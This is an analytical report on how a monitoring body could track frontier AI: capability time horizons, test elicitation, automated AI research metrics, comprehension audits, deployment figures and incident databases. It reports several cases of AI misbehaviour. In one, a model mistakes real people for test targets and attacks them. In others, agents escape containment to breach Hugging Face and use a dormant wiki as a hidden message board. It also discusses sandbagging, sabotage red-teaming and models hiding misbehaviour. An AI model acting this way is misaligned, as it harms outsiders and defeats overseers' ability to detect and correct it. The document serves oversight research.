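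This is faster than even well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range, with a month of the year left.

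### How far to trust the horizon

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the published figures could be too low.

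When tasks take humans ten times as long, they are not always harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This distorts the early part of the trend more than the part that today's models have reached.

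METR describes several limits of the time horizon. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. It covers little outside software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people whose times set the human baseline are new to each task, so a 40-hour horizon corresponds to a week's work by a new contractor, and an experienced employee might need much less. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and models do worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added work that needs judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, on which models still fell short of people.

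Models can do much worse in ordinary work than their benchmark results would predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's series with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal reports internal horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam's ratios are rough because he inferred the METR-style horizons from Epoch's index instead of measuring them. But Hong (2026) also found that models fell short in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

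A monitoring body could therefore use the horizon to see how fast models are improving at checkable technical work, but not to predict when they will replace a particular profession. The horizon may be more accurate for cyberattacks, because an attack, like a METR task, either works or doesn't.

### Other series to build on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest government series of test results for frontier models. It began testing in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 models. Models completed about half of the cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months. In simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to another computer, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These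 figures are a year old, which is a long time at these rates of improvement, but AISI's approach suits a monitoring body because the same institute tests many companies' models in the areas that matter most.

AISI later found that two recent Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model reached a dangerous level of hacking skill in January, anyone with enough chips might be able to run an equally skilled model between May and August, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Governments would have four to seven months to strengthen their defences, or less if the gap keeps shrinking.

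The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, compare AI with the full range of human abilities. They use nine scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction and handling physical objects. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to performance that matches people's. The OECD's experts placed the best systems of late 2024 at level two or three on every scale. Governments can use the indicators to think about schools and jobs, but they are too coarse for early warning, since a model could become much better at hacking without moving up a level on any scale.

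National results would be more useful if a monitoring body could combine them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the government testing institutes, has tried this in joint tests. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method and model setup could change the results. A second exercise covered ten languages, and the participants concluded that people still needed to check the automated grading. In the third, in July 2025, they tested agents and focused on comparing methods because agent testing was still new.

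If two institutes report scores of 40% and 55% for different models, the difference may come from the institutes' testing rather than the models. A monitoring body could ask every institute to test the same reference model first, much as laboratories check their instruments on a standard sample. It could then correct for an institute whose scores were consistently too high or too low, though probably not for one that tested some models well and others badly.

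### Tests that become too easy

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. To estimate it, evaluators need tasks that the model often fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated, and many different curves fit the results about equally well. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

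Another suite has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra came so close to a perfect score on them that its time horizon could be anywhere between 8 minutes and an hour.

Adding harder tasks helps, but paying specialists to spend a week or more on each one, several times over, is expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take people at least eight hours, only 5 had measured human times. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates, according to Faisal. METR can now measure more capable models, but the human times it measures them against are less certain.

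Updates also take time. As of October, METR's series had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. At November's rate, the longest horizon more than triples in six months, so a body that relied on the published series could be badly out of date without knowing it.

### Models tested below their best

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A weak scaffold, a short time limit or the wrong setting can hide an ability that a determined user would find. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much one setting, reasoning effort, matters. The organisers ran the same model at six effort levels on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games.

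| Effort setting | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2% |
| Low | 17.5% |
| Medium | 38.6% |
| High | 54.8% |
| Extra high | 59.3% |
| Maximum | 62.7% |

Astra scored lower at low effort than at none, so an evaluator can't safely test one or two settings and guess the rest. Cost didn't predict the scores either, because the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six. If one institute tested Astra at medium effort and another at maximum, they would report 39% and 63% for the same model, and a reader might mistake the difference for several months of progress.

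Capability tests mostly err by underestimating models. A model can score below its ability for many reasons, but it can't easily score above it except by cheating or through leaked answers. A monitoring body should therefore take a low score on a dangerous-capability test to mean that nobody has got the model to do the task yet, and ask how hard the evaluators tried.

### Models that recognise a test

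An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. The result is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. But the remaining 4% of cases give evaluators little to compare the others with.

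A model might recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly. That would be hard to tell apart from weak elicitation, since both produce a low score.

Recognising that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

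Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. The July incident supports this, because the model was wrong about what was real.

According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the incident also led the institute to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and rethought how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October. A monitoring body that relied on AISI alone would have had no new results on the most dangerous cyber abilities during the pause.

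### Models that nobody outside has tested

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so the published trend covers only released models. Companies are usually already using newer ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study done from inside the company, gives some evidence of how much newer internal models are than public ones. One of its charts includes models identified only by number next to the public ones. In comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) points out that two of the numbered models share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend. Another, Model 4, scored so well that dprkay assumed it belonged to Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. This is one reader's interpretation of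 a chart, and Anthropic may have released Model 4 since. Still, it suggests that the lead of internal models over public ones varies a lot, from a few weeks to something more like a new generation, and outsiders can't tell how large it is at any given time.

### What evaluators are doing about it

If a company's training data includes a test's questions, its model can score well from memory. METR already keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests models with published weights, uses only hosting services that agree to keep no data. This protects against leaked answers, but a model can still detect that it is being tested.

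An evaluator who tests a model every few weeks during training can see it approach a dangerous level before training ends. If one ability suddenly falls while the others keep rising, the evaluator also has reason to suspect that the tests are not drawing out the model's full ability or that the model is holding back. Some companies run repeated tests for their own purposes. Anthropic, for example, has described running dangerous-capability tests on several snapshots of a model during training. Outsiders have no regular series of such results.

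METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can study models in internal use, though a company that grants access may also restrict what they publish. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Governments that received such conclusions from a monitoring body would have to take much of them on trust.

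Common reporting formats are the least advanced. Some of the tools exist, since AISI has published its Inspect testing software and, in June 2026, other parts of its research code. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for things such as test results and benchmarking tools. Judging by the joint tests, the format would have to include the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the effort setting, the limits on time and tokens, and the number of attempts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta, SpaceX and every Chinese developer are not on the list Government.nl published.

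## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

A capability test may show that a model can run a machine-learning experiment, but not whether its developer lets it run real ones or whether anyone checks the results. To find that out, a monitoring body would need to measure what happens inside the company.

AI research involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A company automates this work to the extent that it uses AI for any of these steps. A researcher might only ask a model for suggestions, or might leave a team of agents to do everything from the idea to the analysis.

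AI models can help to build better models, which can then help to build the next ones, so new capabilities could arrive sooner than past trends imply. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

Automation can also reduce the number of people who understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. The paper also points out that rules that take effect only at release don't cover the research that models do during internal deployment.

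### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to think about this and 14 metrics for tracking it. In their terms, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code that an AI has written. The oversight gap is then a subtraction:

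oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is what the company has available for checking. Capacity limits how much oversight the company can achieve, but the company may not use all of it. If it has 50 engineers who could review AI-written code and tells them to skip reviews before a deadline, its capacity stays the same but its oversight gap grows.

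Chan and colleagues look for changes, such as demand for oversight rising faster than the amount of checking. They don't estimate how much oversight a company needs in total, because people disagree about how much is worthwhile.

Automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking. Agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI could also help build better oversight tools, and if models come to make fewer mistakes than people, their work will need less checking. Programming languages are a precedent. They let developers write much more complex software than they could in low-level machine instructions, and the software still does roughly what they intend.

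Automating AI research could also widen the gap in oversight. AI agents can produce more code and experiments than people can review, and some of their results may be hard to follow. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check this work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. If each new model is a bigger advance than the last, the decision to build it also has higher stakes. In an extreme case, a handful of people could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop, and hardly anyone would be able to stop them.

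In the short run, the gap looks more likely to widen than to narrow. The volume of work rises as soon as a company runs more agents, but the gap narrows only if the company spends the time it saves on checking rather than on building the next model. The advantage of detailed logs may not last either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

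Which research speeds up also matters. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. Benchmark scores show whether capabilities have improved, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can look as though it has become safer. But if AI were especially good at defensive work, such as forecasting how attackers might use a new capability, faster research could leave everyone better protected.

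### The fourteen metrics

The table lists the metrics with the authors' ratings. Feasibility is how easily a company could collect the data, and sensitivity is how much it could lose by sharing them.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experimental | AI compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
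| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Misalignment evaluations | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Improvements in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Survey | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
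| Operational | Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
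| Organisational | AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Metrics that are easy to share mostly describe what models can do. Metrics of how a company uses and checks its models tend to be more sensitive, and they are the ones outsiders can't reproduce.

Many of the 14 indicators lag behind automation, because they record work that AI has already taken over. But automation comes before the capabilities it helps to produce, so a measurement of automation that is three months late could still give early warning of a more capable model.

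### Experiments and surveys

Evaluators measure performance on research tasks by giving a model tasks such as replicating a published paper or picking which idea to test, then comparing its results with those of human experts. This is a leading indicator, because a model can often do a kind of work in a test before a company trusts it to do that work in practice. Companies already publish many such results, though they may leave out weak ones. If evaluators scored safety tasks and capabilities tasks separately, they could see which kind of research AI was likely to speed up more. But most existing tasks are in software engineering, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model could choose a research direction.

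Oversight red-teaming tests a company's checks on its AI systems. The company builds a sealed-off copy of its research environment, instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant hidden flaws in code, and counts how many attempts its monitoring detects. If it detects 170 out of 200, the detection rate is 85%. This measures oversight capacity, but it doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions. A realistic copy also takes a lot of work to build.

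A company can ask its researchers how many hours a week AI saves them, and compare the answers from its safety team with those from the team that trains new models. Such surveys are easy to run, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reviewers objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and added that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

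A survey about particular decisions should be more reliable, because respondents can describe something that has just happened. Under the proposal by Chan and colleagues, staff would fill in a short form whenever the company made a major decision, such as starting a large training run, dividing compute among teams or deploying a model. They would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe how they had checked its work. The answers would help estimate both how much checking was needed and how much was done, since AI advice on a major decision needs more checking than advice on a minor one. However, the company must first define which decisions count as major, and staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

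### Records of work and spending

Oversight effectiveness retrospectives examine AI-generated work after a company has started to use it. The company draws a random sample of code changes, analyses of experiments and similar outputs. For each one, it records whether a person reviewed it, whether anybody found a defect, and if so, how severe it was and how long it took to find. This is the only one of the 14 metrics described as tracking the oversight gap directly. It works best for code, where defects are fairly easy to define, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a scientific analysis is flawed. Checks designed to catch human mistakes may also miss the kinds that AI makes.

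The count of subversion incidents covers cases where an AI system tried to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. A company would record how it detected each attempt, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the behaviour looked deliberate or like a misunderstood instruction. A rising count suggests that the work needs more oversight, but it could also mean that detection has improved. A low count provides little reassurance if the company has few ways to detect attempts.

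Capital share, one of the organisational metrics, is easy to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If compute costs rise to $14 billion and the rest stays at $2 billion, the share becomes 87.5%. AI may be doing work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or the company may have paid for a larger training run. How the company divides its compute helps distinguish the two explanations, because automation should increase the share of compute used to run models for the company's own staff.

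Headcount can be a misleading measure of how much research AI does. While AI can do most research tasks but not all, the people who do the rest become more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until automation is nearly complete. Lists of what AI agents may do without human approval are easy to compile, but they show the company's policy, and in practice staff may approve requests without reading them.

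### What governments would receive

Chan and colleagues single out four metrics as candidates for confidential reporting to governments:

- AI use in high-stakes decisions
- AI subversion incidents
- distribution of compute
- capital share of research spending

Companies could report measures of how much of their research AI does as industry-wide totals to protect commercial secrets. A monitoring body would lose a lot of information that way, because a total for five companies could stay nearly flat while one of them handed most of its research to AI agents.

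Data on capital share would probably be available first, since companies already keep the accounts. Data on subversion incidents would take longer because companies would have to agree on a definition and build the software to detect them. Companies might also understate their automation for fear of government intervention, so outsiders would need a way to corroborate the figures.

The four reports don't include oversight retrospectives, so a government that received only these could learn how much work AI does and how often someone catches it misbehaving, but not how many of its ordinary mistakes get past review. A defect rate would provide that information, even if only for code.

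### Reading two metrics together

Suppose a company reports that AI was crucial to 3 of its 20 biggest research decisions in the first quarter and 12 of 20 in the third. Over the same period, the share of AI-written code changes found to have a defect after the company started using them rises from 2% to 4%. Either increase could be harmless by itself, the first if the AI gave good advice and the second if nothing important depended on the code. Together, they suggest that the company is relying on AI for more of its biggest decisions while missing more of the AI's mistakes.

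The next step is to separate the changes that a person reviewed from those that nobody did.

| | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 75% | 25% |
| Defect rate among reviewed changes | 1% | 1% |
| Defect rate among unreviewed changes | 5% | 5% |
| Overall defect rate | 2% | 4% |

In this case the AI is no more error-prone than before, but oversight achieved has fallen because the company has stopped reviewing most of the AI's work. If the company had instead kept reviewing 75% of the changes and both defect rates had doubled, to 2% and 10%, the overall rate would also be 4%. In that case, oversight demand would have risen because the work had become more error-prone or harder to check. More reviewers would solve the first problem, but the second might require the company to stop using the model for that work.

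This analysis could mislead because companies tend to review their riskiest changes first, which makes review look less effective than it is. It also needs a large enough sample. With 500 changes a quarter, the rise from 2% to 4% would be from 10 defects to 20, which could be due to chance. With 2,000 changes, it would be from 40 to 80, which almost certainly wouldn't be due to chance.

### What OpenAI publishes

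OpenAI now publishes some figures of this kind. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results of the company's latest update. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By type of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

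According to the September report, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November top researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day.

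These figures are good evidence that OpenAI is delegating more of its research, but they are a poor measure of how much faster the research is going. An hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more compute than in 2025. High-level planning, which may be the hardest part to hand over, still made up a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

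The success rates also depend on how OpenAI counts. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate could stay the same while automation increases. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so success doesn't mean that an agent worked alone.

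### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data and public benchmarks to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. This means Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work.

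Anthropic has also reported how much code it produces, which is harder to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, has tried to estimate how much research must have sped up to explain the growth in code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. If code output grows much more than that, either the other work has also sped up or much of the new code isn't contributing to finished projects. We can't tell which from the amount of code alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

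A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models are improving. METR did this from inside Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

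Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR's researchers included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers confidently ruled out a faster build-up of training compute as the cause. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

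Neither company's figures show whether its staff understand what the agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues note that the closest measure is how often people intervene in an agent's work. But a researcher who intervenes may have read the code and found a flaw, or may only have noticed that the program crashed. OpenAI's September report also doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research, so a reader can't tell whether safety research is keeping up.

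### The missing threshold

Bodkin and colleagues object that Chan and colleagues propose metrics without setting a level at which anyone must act. For example, if a company's capital share rises from 75% to 87.5%, nobody has agreed whether 87.5% is too high.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Whether Anthropic had passed that level in August depends on the definition of "substantially automates". The company was at 26% if the term means that AI leads the work, but far above 50% if it means that AI collaborates in the work.

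A percentage can also understate the change that matters most. Suppose AI does 95% of research instantly and people do the other 5% at their usual speed. Research can then go at most 20 times as fast. If AI takes over the last 5%, that limit disappears, although the metric rises by only five points. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a company could automate nearly everything with little effect on progress until it removed one final bottleneck, such as the need for people to set the direction of research.

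Anthropic has its own threshold in its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from automation rather than extra compute or other inputs. In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic study, thinks it already has.

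It is difficult to tell whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, because the estimates fall on both sides of two. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document. There the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

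Measurement is harder still because some of the speedup may not come from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7. Counting only AI's contribution would put the company further below the threshold than counting the total. Besides a numerical threshold in a policy, a monitoring body would need an agreed method of calculation and someone other than the company to apply it.

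### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold, based on whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors spend months inside the company following its research. They choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training method or a completed experiment, and study its code, design and results. They then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material first.

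The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They must also know their findings and analysis well. They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer on each important point.

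The auditors then give one of three grades.

- A pass means that the team showed adequate understanding in every area that the auditors examined.
- A conditional pass means that the team has a gap in a less critical area and must close it by a deadline.
- A failure means that the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap.

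After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Teams could appeal. The company could not punish individuals for a poor result, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

Auditors can't examine everything, so the number of audits matters. If a fraction f of a company's work would fail and the auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

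chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 for the same chance. They can improve the odds by looking first at work that shows signs of little human attention, such as large code changes with few review comments. The metrics could therefore help auditors decide where to look, even without a threshold.

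To see whether human attention is falling, Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI software projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%, to about 2.8 times the earlier level. Over the same period, human review comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, comments per line would fall to about 35% of the earlier rate. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but have far more code to read, though the figures for code and comments cover slightly different groups. Frontier companies may also review their private code differently.

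Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would need about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company's staff, not counting the time to set up access. That is little time for a company of this size. Finding the auditors would be harder, because they need the expertise of a frontier researcher and must not depend on the company for income or continued access. The pilot might also be inconclusive, because if every team passed, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy.

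A monitoring body could ask for the number of audits, the share that teams failed and the time each team took to recover, none of which would reveal how a company trains its models. It would have to treat the pass rate only as a measure of whether people understand their work, because a team can pass by clearly explaining a decision that turns out to be bad.

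## Tracking deployment, incidents and near misses

Deployment figures show how many opportunities a model has to do what capability tests show it can do. A model that can break into computer networks is far more dangerous when it is connected to a power company's control room than when three researchers are testing it on an isolated machine.

### What deployment figures add

Companies most often announce how many users they have, but that figure counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who leaves a hundred agents running overnight. The number of agents can mislead too. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for a single set of hacking tests, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR study of the Hugging Face break-in.

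Agent-hours, the total time that agents spend running, would be a better unit, especially if companies broke them down by what the agents are allowed to do. Suppose a company's customers run agents for 10 million hours a month all year, but the share of that time in which agents may act on outside systems without human approval rises from 5% to 20%. Those hours would quadruple, from 500,000 to 2 million a month, while the total stayed the same.

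Where the agents work also matters. If a bank, a hospital and a power company all depend on one model, a single fault could disrupt all three at once, and none of them would see the danger from its own records.

| Figure | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Number of users | The developer, which publishes it when it chooses |
| Agent-hours | The developer or the cloud company that runs the model |
| What agents may do | Partly the developer, partly the customer |
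| Critical services that depend on a model | Each operator, for its own systems only |
| Use of models with published weights | Nobody, because anyone can run a copy |

No public body combines the operators' records across industries and countries, but EU financial rules offer a precedent for one industry. Since January 2025, they have required banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which regulators use to find suppliers that many firms depend on.

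Regulators have begun to ask developers how people use their models. In October the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions on several topics, including how they monitor that use. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

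Deployment is a leading indicator, and data on it could arrive within days because companies already meter use to bill for it. But billing records leave out much of what happens inside the developer. For example, the model mainly responsible for the July break-in had no customers.

### How an event becomes a data point

An incident appears in statistics only if somebody notices it, decides that it counts and reports it. Suppose 100 incidents occur at a company in a year. The company notices 50, judges 20 of those to be reportable and reports 16. If better monitoring lets it notice 75 the next year and nothing else changes, it will report 24. Reports will have risen by half even though the number of incidents stayed the same.

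Detection is a serious weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language website as a message board for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Independent researchers also revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but not that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

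An incident's classification can change as the facts emerge. OpenAI first treated the July break-in as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways nobody intended. A database that recorded only the first label would misclassify the event, so someone has to follow up each report, often for months.

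Two public collections of AI incidents use press reports, so they don't depend on companies for information. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and summarise news stories. It also covers hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, takes submissions that human editors check, and groups news stories about the same event under one number. It had more than 1,000 numbered incidents by the end of 2025.

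Automated collection can count one event several times. The OECD's monitor has at least four entries on the July break-in and its aftermath:

- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 21 July 2026
- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, 25 July
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, 28 July
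- *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, 19 August

The third entry adds four other platforms that the first doesn't mention, so an analyst can't simply delete the later ones as duplicates.

Collections of press reports can be compiled without anyone's permission and cover every country with a free press, but they miss whatever journalists don't hear about. Compulsory reports can reveal events that never made the news, but there are very few of these reports so far. Public sources confirm one or two filings with the AI Office about OpenAI's agents, and none with California.

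### What a rising count means

A rising incident count can mean that AI is doing more harm, that people are using it more, or that companies are reporting a larger share of incidents. To tell these apart, a monitoring body needs to know how much AI was used and what share of incidents was reported. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that companies reported | 20 | 60 |
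| Agent-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
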